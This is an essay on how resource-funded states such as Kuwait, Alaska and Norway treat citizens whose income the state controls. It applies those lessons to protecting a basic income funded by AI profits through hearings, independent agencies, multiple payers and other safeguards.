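Critics say the government is also punishing opponents. It withdrew the citizenship of Mohammed al-Mail, an activist who has had asylum in Britain since 2017. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Authorities continue to use nationality as a political weapon against dissidents* describes several more activists who lost theirs in the summer of 2026. The delegation told the UN committee that one journalist had lost his citizenship because he had voluntarily become an American, and that prosecutors had charged him with spreading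 false information. Dual nationality may well be the legal ground in such a case, but the government is still using the rule politically if it enforces it when someone becomes a nuisance.

Kuwait's new citizenship law, Decree-Law 52, took effect on 13 April 2026. It classifies decisions about nationality as sovereign acts that no court can review, and lets officials use DNA and biometric tests as evidence (Pavithran, in *Kuwait issues major amendments to citizenship law under new decree*). The children of naturalised citizens now generally count as naturalised too. Naturalised citizens and their descendants can't vote or stand for office, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026), so the law also affects many people who keep their citizenship.

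In July Kuwait's government closed the remaining routes to naturalisation, though it let Kuwaiti women who marry foreigners keep their own citizenship (ADHRB's *Kuwait’s citizenship law overhaul amid mass revocations and growing human rights concerns*). In August it replaced the paper nationality certificate with an electronic one, Ajel reports. Women who lost their citizenship in 2024 had to hand in their documents in person, but the government could presumably cancel an electronic certificate without anyone appearing.

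### Whether oil explains it

Oil gives Kuwait's rulers an unusual incentive to expel citizens, because a state that shares out oil money saves whatever it was paying them, while a state that taxes wages loses revenue when it expels a worker. If a fixed sum went equally to all citizens, removing 4.6% of them would raise everyone else's share by 4.8%, and removing a fifth would raise it by 25%. Kuwait has run deficits for much of the past decade and spends 80% of its budget on subsidies and salaries. Andrew McIntosh of Salam thinks protecting the welfare system is part of the motive for removing citizens.

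But Kuwait has lived on oil for more than 70 years, so oil alone can't explain why this began in 2024. Kuwait also had a new emir. He complained about citizenship in his first speech to parliament, four days after taking office, and later promised to return Kuwait to its native people "free of the impurities that have clung to it".

These ideas are older than his reign. The 1959 nationality law favoured families settled in Kuwait before 1920. In 2009 a politician, Mohammed al-Juwaihel, started a television channel that accused Bedouin tribes of secretly being Saudis who wanted Kuwait's wealth. A pressure group later campaigned to withdraw citizenship from supposed forgers, and opposed a proposal to give judges the final decision.

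Citizenship was also a tool in Kuwait's parliamentary politics long before people were stripped of it on this scale. In the 1960s and 1970s Jaber al-Ali, who hoped to become crown prince, needed parliament's approval, so he had large numbers of Bedouin registered as full citizens who could vote. The Bedouin share of the electorate rose from 21% in 1963 to 45% in 1975, according to figures by the political scientist Jill Crystal, cited in New Lines Magazine. Their descendants became the core of the opposition. In Jadaliyya's *Denaturalization in Kuwait*, a discussion among scholars, Claire Beaugrand argues that the emir wants to reverse that political integration and return to a smaller, more loyal body of citizens.

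Taking citizenship from tens of thousands of people who had shown no disloyalty also doesn't fit well with the usual theory of oil states, which is that rulers buy loyalty with benefits. According to another part of the Jadaliyya discussion, the campaign upends models that explain Gulf citizenship mainly by oil money. Governments can do this without oil. In 2013 the Dominican Republic's highest constitutional court retroactively denied citizenship to well over 100,000 people, mostly of Haitian descent.

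Nativism and the fight with parliament therefore seem to explain the timing and the choice of victims better than oil does. Oil probably explains why losing her status hurts a Kuwaiti so much, since so much of her income depends on it, and why the state can do without her.

Two episodes in Kuwait support the idea that rulers treat people better when they need them. After Iraq invaded in 1990, the ruling family wanted its people's support and international backing, and it later gave the children of naturalised citizens full political rights. When Iran attacked Kuwait in February 2026, the government stopped announcing withdrawals of citizenship, then resumed within days of the ceasefire. Officials may have paused only because they were busy with the war.

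Kuwaitis' votes might have protected them, because a sitting parliament could have questioned the interior minister and perhaps forced him out. But the emir closed parliament before most of the withdrawals happened.

### Alaska's dividend

In Alaska, no governor can pick a critic and stop her oil money. The dividend has shrunk for everyone instead.

The state puts at least a quarter of its mineral royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which voters created in 1976. Since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend, whatever their income. Under the formula in state law, officials add up the fund's realised earnings over five years, take 21% of the total, and divide half of that among the people who qualify. If the fund had earned $20 billion over five years and 600,000 people qualified, each would get

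0.5 × 0.21 × $20,000,000,000 / 600,000 = $3,500

In 2016, when oil prices had collapsed and Alaska was short of money, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend, reducing it from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. A state senator, Bill Wielechowski, and two former senators sued. In *Wielechowski v. State* (2017) the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them. The state constitution forbids setting revenue aside in advance for a particular purpose, and the court held that the 1976 amendment made an exception for money going into the fund but not for dividends paid out of it. The legislature must therefore approve the dividend every year, and the governor can veto it. Neither has to follow the dividend formula that is still in the law.

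| Year | Dividend per person |
|---|---|
| 1982 | $1,000 |
| 2015 | $2,072 |
| 2016 | $1,022 |
| 2020 | $992 |
| 2022 | $3,284, including an energy payment |
| 2024 | $1,702, including an energy payment |
| 2025 | $1,000 |

The 2025 dividend was the same dollar amount as the 1982 dividend, which would be worth about $3,300 adjusted for inflation. The formula would have paid roughly $3,800. The record payment came in 2022, when oil prices were high and the governor was seeking re-election.

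Alaskans have strongly defended the dividend. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% opposed spending any of the fund's earnings on government. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising full dividends, but legislators kept paying less. Nearly all voters receive the dividend, but they also want schools and roads, and Alaska has no state income tax to help fund them. Cutting the dividend by $1,000 costs a surgeon and a cleaner the same amount, whereas an income tax would cost the surgeon much more, so voters with good wages can reasonably prefer the cut. If nobody had wages, this division between high and low earners would largely disappear.

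The US Supreme Court has also stopped Alaska from ranking its residents. The state's original plan would have paid adults $50 for each year they had lived there since statehood in 1959, but the Court struck it down in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982) because it treated newcomers as lesser citizens. Kuwait has a much harsher hierarchy in its nationality law, and no court there can review it. Alaska does withhold dividends from some people convicted of serious crimes, but it does so under a published rule that they can challenge.

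Alaska is not a model of life without wages, because the 2025 dividend would have covered only one month of the welder's basic needs, and most Alaskan adults work and pay federal taxes.

### Norway's oil and Norway's taxes

Norway adopted its constitution in 1814, made its governments answer to parliament in 1884 and gave women the vote in 1913. Oil companies found Norway's first big oil field in 1969. By then the country had independent courts, a professional civil service, strong unions and voters who were used to removing governments.

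The Norwegian state takes most of the profit from oil and gas and saves it in a fund that invests abroad. Under a rule that the parties have broadly supported since 2001, governments aim to spend only the fund's expected real return, now set at 3% a year. The fund held about 20 trillion kroner in late 2025, so 3% is about 600 billion kroner a year, or roughly 107,000 kroner for each of Norway's 5.6 million people. If the state paid this out equally, each person would get about $10,700 a year at 10 kroner to the dollar, which is less than the $13,500 assumed for the welder.

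Norway puts its oil money into the ordinary budget rather than paying it out as a dividend, and Norwegians still pay substantial income taxes and a 25% tax on most purchases. Strictly speaking, Norway is therefore a tax-funded state with a very large resource income. It may have succeeded because its institutions were strong enough to control that money, or because its government still needed taxpayers and so stayed responsive to them. A single case isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Only the first would be very reassuring for a democracy whose people no longer earned wages, because the second depends on the government needing their taxes.

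### How AI income would differ from oil income

The comparison with the Gulf looks too pessimistic. Many oil states became rich before they had independent courts or competitive elections, but several of the countries most likely to receive large AI profits are old democracies, so their starting point is closer to Norway's than to Kuwait's.

A government funded by AI profits might also have less incentive to exclude people than one funded by oil. Oil revenue depends on how much is in the ground and what buyers will pay, so each additional citizen takes a share from the others. If automated production kept growing quickly, sharing it widely would cost the existing recipients less. The political scientist Thad Dunning argues in *Crude Democracy* (2008) that in very unequal countries, oil can support democracy by paying for benefits that poor voters would otherwise fund by taxing the wealthy,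 which gives the wealthy less reason to back a coup. AI profits might not have this effect, since the wealthy would own many of the companies being taxed.

A government usually owns the oil under its territory and can hire someone else to pump it, while AI profits depend on chips, software and data centres that private companies control, often across several countries. Those companies could resist a government that abused its revenue, or threaten to leave unless it did what they wanted. Countries that only used foreign AI might collect very little, much as oil producers did before the 1970s.

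In other ways, oil states may give too hopeful a picture, because they still need people and a government with capable enough AI might not. Kuwait relies on its citizens to staff ministries and the police, and on migrants for most other work. Alaska and Norway tax or benefit from economies in which most adults have jobs.

Oil income is also unreliable, which sometimes forces rulers to tax their people. Oman plans to introduce the Gulf's first personal income tax in 2028, at 5% on high incomes, partly to rely less on oil. If AI profits fell, a government whose people earned no wages could not make up the loss by taxing wages.

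## Safeguards and how far each one reaches

The experience of oil states suggests that a government with less need of its people's taxes has fewer reasons to treat them well. Recipients would then depend more on safeguards, meaning rules and designs that make their income hard to stop. Each safeguard limits some forms of power over recipients but not others. For example, a hearing can save one person's payment, but it can't prevent a cut to everyone's payments.

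### A hearing before the payment stops

Until the late 1960s, New York officials could stop a person's welfare without warning. Juan DeJesus lost his payments for refusing drug counselling, although he said he didn't use drugs. His payments resumed the day after he sued. Recipients could ask for a hearing after their payments stopped, and state rules required it within ten working days, but officials admitted they didn't meet the deadline.

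The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that a state must hold a hearing before it cuts off someone's welfare benefits. The agency has to tell the recipient its reasons in good time. She can speak in person, question the witnesses against her and bring a lawyer, though the state needn't pay for one. The person who decides the case must not have taken part in the original decision, and must rely only on the legal rules and the evidence presented at the hearing.

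The judges worried mainly about delay. Someone whose aid stops during a dispute may lose "the very means by which to live while he waits", and a person looking for food has little time to fight an agency. The judges accepted that the government would pay some ineligible people in the meantime and probably never recover the money.

Justice Hugo Black dissented, partly because the government would have to keep paying people it believed to be cheating. He also warned that officials who couldn't remove people quickly would take longer to approve them. This second objection points to a real weakness, because the ruling helps the welder from the earlier examples keep a payment she already has but doesn't help her while she waits for a first one.

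Hearings work best for correcting mistakes about one person. They also make it riskier for officials to cut someone off for political reasons, because the officials have to invent a justification and defend it to someone who didn't make the decision.

In 1976 the Court narrowed the right in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976) reproduces. Eldridge was a disabled worker whose benefits had stopped after officials decided he had recovered. The Court said judges should weigh what the person stands to lose, how far extra procedure would reduce mistakes, and what it would cost the government. It held that the government could stop Eldridge's payments after letting him respond in writing and give him a hearing later, even though a decision from a hearing took more than a year at the time.

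One reason was that disability decisions rest mostly on medical reports. Another was that disability benefits don't depend on need, so a disabled worker probably had something else to live on. The judges mentioned savings, relatives' earnings, private insurance and other public benefits.

Without wages, much of that list disappears. A year without payments would leave the welder $10,000 short even after she had spent her savings. But a universal basic income (UBI) doesn't depend on need either, so a government could cite *Eldridge* to argue that it owed her no hearing before stopping her payments. A court that considered the reasoning in *Eldridge* should reject that argument. She would be safer if the law that created the income also required the hearing.

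### Laws that a hearing can't overturn

In 1981 Congress changed how earnings affected food stamp benefits, which reduced or ended them for some working families. Massachusetts sent more than 16,000 households a notice that didn't tell them how much they would lose. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Atkins v. Parker* (1985) that the notice was good enough, because "the legislative process provides all the process that is due" when a law changes everyone's benefits. A household could still use a hearing to correct a mistake in its own payment, but not to challenge the cut.

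A legislature can also remove the entitlement that a hearing protects. Most of the plaintiffs in *Goldberg* received Aid to Families with Dependent Children, which Congress replaced in 1996. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 601. Purpose*, the new programme's statute doesn't entitle any individual or family to assistance. States can still create an entitlement in their own laws.

A hearing also does not help people excluded by a political condition in the law itself, because it would only confirm that the condition applies to them. American law generally bars a household from joining the food stamp programme while one of its members is on strike, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, which defended the rule in court. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in 1988.

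A constitutional entitlement can block some of these laws. In 2019 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that human dignity guarantees everyone a minimum to live on. It stopped officials from cutting the standard benefit by 60% or more for breaches of work-related duties, but allowed cuts of up to 30%. Under the same limit, a 30% cut would leave the welder with $787.50 a month. She would be $212.50 short of subsistence, and her savings would last nine months instead of two.

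The German court made an exception, however, for people who refuse a suitable job, and in 2024 the government used it to let officials withdraw their whole standard payment for up to two months. A more determined government could amend the constitution, appoint friendlier judges or suspend the relevant articles, as Kuwait's emir did with parts of his country's constitution.

The US Constitution protects recipients much less. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the pension case about a deported former communist, the Supreme Court said it would overturn such a cut only if it was "patently arbitrary" and had no rational justification. The Court also noted that Congress had expressly kept the right to change or repeal any part of the Social Security Act.

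### Limits on what officials can do with welfare data

A law can forbid anyone to use benefit records for anything except paying benefits. This would make it harder for a political party to match recipients against a list of its opponents, or for a lender to find out when recipients are paid. But the law would cost money if it also stopped useful comparisons, such as checking payments against the US death file, so a sensible law would list the comparisons it allows and forbid the rest.

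Such bans have a mixed record. South Africa's contract with Cash Paymaster Services contained one, but the company's sister firms sold loans to recipients anyway. In June 2026, a judge ruled against the expanded American citizenship database because of a ban Congress had passed, but many states had already used the database to check their voter rolls.

Letting recipients see who had looked at their records would help. Estonia lets people check online which public bodies have consulted much of the data it holds about them. This would expose a缩caseworker who looked out of curiosity, but it wouldn't protect recipients from a government that had changed the law. In 1942 the US Congress suspended the confidentiality of census records, and the next year the Census Bureau gave the Treasury the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area. If an agency never collected the data,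 or has already deleted it, recipients don't have to rely on a later government to keep it confidential.

### Paying while the dispute runs

Agencies can also keep paying by default until someone has decided the case. American rules require this for many recipients of Supplemental Security Income (SSI), which supports poor people who are old, blind or disabled. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notice of intended action affecting recipient's payment status* (2022), a recipient who appeals within ten days of receiving a notice keeps her old payment until the first decision on her appeal.

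People later sued the Social Security Administration (SSA) because it had mishandled their appeals and they had lost benefits as a result. A 2023 settlement extended the ten-day deadline for appealing to 60 days, according to Nassau Suffolk Law Services. But only people who appeal within ten days avoid an interruption in payments, as the SSA (2024) tells its staff to explain. Someone who took six weeks to find a lawyer could have her payments restored after she had already missed a rent payment.

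Appeals about whether a person is still disabled have a separate rule, and the agency often breaks it. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Statutory Benefit Continuation for Disability Beneficiaries* (2023) found errors in 47% of the 550 cases it sampled. About half the errors were in documentation, but the auditors estimate that about 20,000 people who had asked for continued payments missed out on $298 million, or roughly $15,000 each. One man returned every form ten days after the date on his notice, and an employee's mistake still cost him and his child more than $17,000.

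Recipients had to ask for the money on a paper form. If payments continued unless a recipient declined them, a lost form or a distracted clerk would do less harm. Continued payments would still frighten some people, because anyone who loses the appeal must repay them.

Funding can also continue by default. During the 2025 government shutdown, Social Security pensions arrived as usual while food benefits stopped. The law permanently authorizes pension payments from trust funds, whereas Congress must approve new money for food benefits. A similar rule for a basic income would stop politicians from threatening everyone's income by refusing to pass a budget. They could still vote to cut it, and payments would have to fall if the fund behind them ran out of money.

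### An independent agency

An independent paying agency would have its own budget and a head whom ministers couldn't dismiss for refusing an order. This would mainly protect individuals from having their payments cut off, since the legislature would still set the amount.

Congress made the Social Security Administration an independent agency in 1995 and let the president remove its head only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. In 2021, government lawyers concluded that the president could ignore this limit, and President Biden dismissed the commissioner. When the Department of Homeland Security asked the agency for help against immigrants in 2025, the agency had only an acting head, who agreed the same evening.

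The false death entries also show that independence depends on who can edit the records. One office refused to enter the deaths, so the technology office entered them. The software could have required approval from both offices, much as banks often require two employees to approve a large transfer. Requiring both approvals would take more staff time and slightly slow honest corrections, and it would fail if the same minister could replace the people in both offices.

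Central banks are the usual model for this kind of independence, but Turkey's president replaced three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021. If an agency were truly independent, voters would find it hard to remove a head who abused its power.

### Several payers

People are much less likely to lose their whole income if it comes from several payers that decide independently. When federal food benefits stopped in November 2025, Virginia and New Mexico put their own money onto recipients' cards. This helped, but a fault in the card system would have stopped these payments too, and few states could have replaced the whole federal benefit for long.

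The welder's $1,125 might come partly from a national agency, partly from her city and partly from a public fund, each with its own money, staff and list of recipients. A foreign fund would be the hardest payer for her government to control, though the government could still block the money at a local bank. If each payer spent $5 a month per recipient on administration, three payers would cost $10 a month more than one, or a little under 1% of her income.

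A government can undo this protection by ordering every payer to block the same list of people, as Canada did with its banks in 2022. Some payers might refuse or go to court, which could give someone on the list a few more weeks of income but wouldn't protect them for good.

### Separate registers and credentials

If each agency keeps its own register, an official who changes one record can't automatically stop everything else a person receives. But people then have to report the same birth or new address several times, and a government takes longer to find everyone who needs money after an earthquake.

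Agencies could keep most of the benefit of shared data by treating another agency's entry as a reason to check before acting on it. If a bank were told that a customer had died, it would try to contact her before freezing her account. This would have helped many of the immigrants whom the SSA recorded as dead. But checking requires staff who can ask questions, and managers under pressure to save money would be tempted to let the software act on its own.

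Credentials that can't be linked across uses go further, because they prevent the payer from telling which claim is the welder's. But the issuer can still refuse to renew her credential.

Anonymous credentials are also hard to combine with the legal safeguards. A recipient who appeals has to reveal which claim is hers. If she loses her phone, an office has to cancel the old credential before issuing a new one, or she could collect twice. That office must be able to link her to her credential, which restores some of the power the design was meant to remove. Means-tested benefits would be harder still, since the payer would need to know her income without learning who she was.

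### Cash, paper and open standards

People who fail a scan or lose their login need another way to collect their money. Andhra Pradesh's smartcard scheme kept a cash fallback and still greatly reduced theft, though the fallback made some fraud possible and somebody had to transport the cash.

Offline electronic money can offer some of the same protection. The European Commission's proposal for a digital euro includes a version that would store money on the user's device, so two people could pay each other without a network. Freezing an account on a central ledger wouldn't immediately stop someone from spending money already on her phone, but it would stop her from getting more. The proposal would also limit how much a device could hold, to discourage money laundering.

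A government can make a fallback useless without abolishing it, by closing offices until the nearest one is a day's journey away. South Africa's social security agency closed most of its paypoints, apparently without meaning to punish anyone.

Open standards make it easier for the state to replace a company, because any qualified bank can read the cards and any qualified contractor can take over the records. In the earlier example of vendor lock-in, the current company could charge up to $92 million a year because switching would cost $60 million. If open standards reduced that cost to $10 million, the company could charge no more than $82 million a year.

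The contract also has to give the government ownership of the fingerprints and account records. Otherwise a company could follow every technical standard and still refuse to hand over the data. Officials could still favour a company by writing a tender that only it could win. Open standards don't protect recipients from the government, because they only limit the contractor's power over it.

### Owning shares instead of receiving transfers

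Some proposals would give citizens shares in AI companies, or in a public fund that owns such shares. Growiec and colleagues point out in their survey that payments from shares would grow with the value of capital, whereas a basic income grows only if politicians keep raising it. Universal shares could also reduce the need for heavy taxes on capital, so owners might have less reason to move it abroad. One version would base each firm's contribution on its sales in the country, so a firm couldn't avoid contributing simply by moving its headquarters.

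Ownership may also bring better legal protection. The Constitution requires the US government to pay fair compensation when it takes someone's property, but Congress owed Nestor nothing when it stopped his pension. If courts treated the welder's shares as ordinary property, taking them would be much harder than ending a benefit.

It isn't certain that they would. Growiec and colleagues think people must not be able to sell or accumulate these shares, because ownership would otherwise become concentrated again. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many sold them cheaply for cash. But a share created by law that nobody can sell is rather like a pension, and a court might treat it as one. The rule also means that if the welder fears the government, she can't sell up and leave as an ordinary shareholder could.

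Dividends can stop as easily as transfers. A company's board can keep the profits, or its managers can move them to a subsidiary abroad. A legislature can tax the dividends away or ignore the formula for paying them, as Alaska's legislature has done. A registrar can delete a citizen's name from the list of shareholders, and a bank can freeze the account that receives the money. Voting rights would help with the first of these problems, provided citizens held enough shares to replace the board and could organise to do it.

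### Keys that could halt production

Another proposal would restore something like the power to strike. Every automated factory and data centre would contain a tamper-resistant chip that needed regular cryptographic permission to keep the machines running. Each citizen would hold a key that gave permission by default, but they could withdraw that permission at any time. If fewer than, say, 75% of people gave permission, the chips would shut production down.

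This safeguard addresses the problem that recipients have nothing to withhold. In a country of 100 million adults, a government that halved everyone's income would risk 25 million of them stopping the economy. Unlike the other safeguards, it could make a general cut damaging to a government that no longer cared about votes.

This safeguard would do little for a small minority. If the government cut off a million people, or 1% of the population, they would need more than 24 million others to join them in halting production. Lowering the threshold to 1% would let any group of that size threaten to halt production unless everyone else met its demands.

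A shutdown would also hurt the strikers. The welder has two months of savings, and automated farms and power stations would stop too. Exempting food, electricity and hospitals would make a strike easier to survive, but a government could then seek exemptions for its police robots and favourite factories.

Somebody also has to give each person exactly one key, count the permissions and build the chips. Whoever issues the keys could give extra ones to invented loyal citizens, and whoever counts the permissions could report 80% support when the true figure was 60%. Cryptographic methods can let the public check a count, but they can't force a factory owner to install a chip that works as specified. The payer could make the welder's income depend on leaving her permission switched on. An attacker who broke into the system could halt the economy without any citizen's consent.

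No country has tried this. It would have to be in place before the government and the owners of the machines stopped needing people, because afterwards they would have little reason to accept it.

### Levers and safeguards

| Lever | What helps most | How a determined government or company could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry in the register | Prior hearing, separate registers, approval by two offices | Change the person's legal status first, then her record |
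| Identity check | Cash or paper fallback | Close the offices that provide it |
| Eligibility and conditions | Constitutional minimum, payment during disputes | Amend the constitution or use exceptions |
| Payment file | Independent agency, several payers, unlinkable credentials | Replace the agency's head, or make every payer use one list |
| Bank account | Cash, offline money, a second bank | Issue an emergency order to all banks |
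| Limits on purchases | A right to take payment in cash | Start with an unpopular group |
| Private operator | Open standards, public ownership of the data | Write a tender for one bidder |
| Appeal | Independent judge, deadline, payment until the decision | Starve the tribunal of staff, or repeat the decision by another procedure |
| General cut | Permanent funding, elections, perhaps ownership | Repeal the law, or let inflation erode the payment |

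### When an official records the welder as dead

Suppose a clerk types the wrong number and records the welder as dead. In a combined system, one register controls her digital identity, her whole income and her bank account. That night the software removes her from the payment file, and her bank freezes her $2,000. She gets no warning. Even SSI rules, which normally require advance notice, make an exception when the agency has factual information confirming a death. When she tries to appeal online, her login fails because the system doesn't allow logins for people recorded as dead.

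If the correction takes three months, she is $3,000 short of subsistence. Nobody offered her the hearing she was entitled to, which might well have prevented the shortfall.

In a separated system, a national agency pays her $675 and a public fund pays her $450 from its own list. The clerk's mistake stops the $675. The fund and the bank receive a notice of her death, but they must contact her before acting on it. She goes to a post office with a neighbour and an old identity card, and a post office clerk confirms that she is alive. The agency must then resume payment within five working days while it investigates.

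Now suppose an official deliberately records her as dead after she joins a protest. In the combined system, he can do as much damage as the clerk, and he can also obstruct the correction. In the separated system, he could make the agency ignore the five-day deadline, but she would still receive $450 a month and could draw $550 from her savings. After three months she would have $350 left, and a judge or a journalist would have had time to ask why the agency was refusing to pay her.

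To cut off the rest, an official would need help from the fund and the bank. Their staff might refuse, and his requests would leave evidence. Separation therefore protects well against a clerk's mistake and fairly well against a single official.

It would protect her much less from a new law. If the legislature ended payments to everyone who had belonged to her protest group, the agency could give her proper notice and a fair hearing, and then correctly find that she had been a member. The fund would have to obey the same law. Her remaining defences would be a constitutional court and other people's votes.

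### Fraud and cost

Most of these safeguards also help some people who shouldn't receive the money. In disability cases it finally decided in the four years to February 2022, the SSA had paid about $1.9 billion in SSI and $756 million in disability insurance to people who then lost their appeals. SSI payments were about $5.5 billion in August 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overpayments in the Social Security Administration's Programs*. At that rate, $1.9 billion is roughly 0.7% of four years' SSI spending.

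That seems a reasonable price for keeping people fed while they appeal, especially since most of the money went to people who had qualified before. An agency can spend less by deciding cases faster, since halving the wait roughly halves the cost. Recovering the money afterwards isn't always worthwhile. Auditors found that collection wasn't worth the cost in 20% of a sample of 250 small overpayments of other Social Security benefits, according to the Empire Justice Center's *OIG Report* (2026).

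The judges in *Eldridge* made the best argument against generous safeguards: paying for them may leave less money for deserving recipients. That is true if the budget is fixed. If continued payments cost 0.7% of the welder's basic income, she would lose about $8 a month. She might gladly pay that as insurance, but not if the system were so loose that fake claims took a third of the fund.

Having more payers wouldn't necessarily increase fraud. Someone who invents a person has to fool every payer to collect the full $1,125, so if each payer caught fakes as reliably as a single payer would, the average loss would be the same. But small payers would probably run weaker checks, and cities that didn't share their lists couldn't tell when someone had registered in more than one. Comparing lists only when someone enrols would catch many duplicates without letting one city stop another's payments.

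A UBI makes the trade-off easier, because the payer only has to check that someone is alive, a member of the society and not already enrolled.

Even so, a blanket rule can waste money. If a payer kept sending $1,125 for an extra month after each of the 3 million deaths reported to the SSA every year, it would spend about $3.4 billion before recovering anything from estates. Because so few of the reports are wrong, that is more than $340,000 for each person wrongly listed. Stopping the payment when the report arrives and restarting it within a day if the person turns up alive would cost far less. This can protect against a deliberate false entry only if the clerk who restarts the payment doesn't need permission from the official who stopped it.
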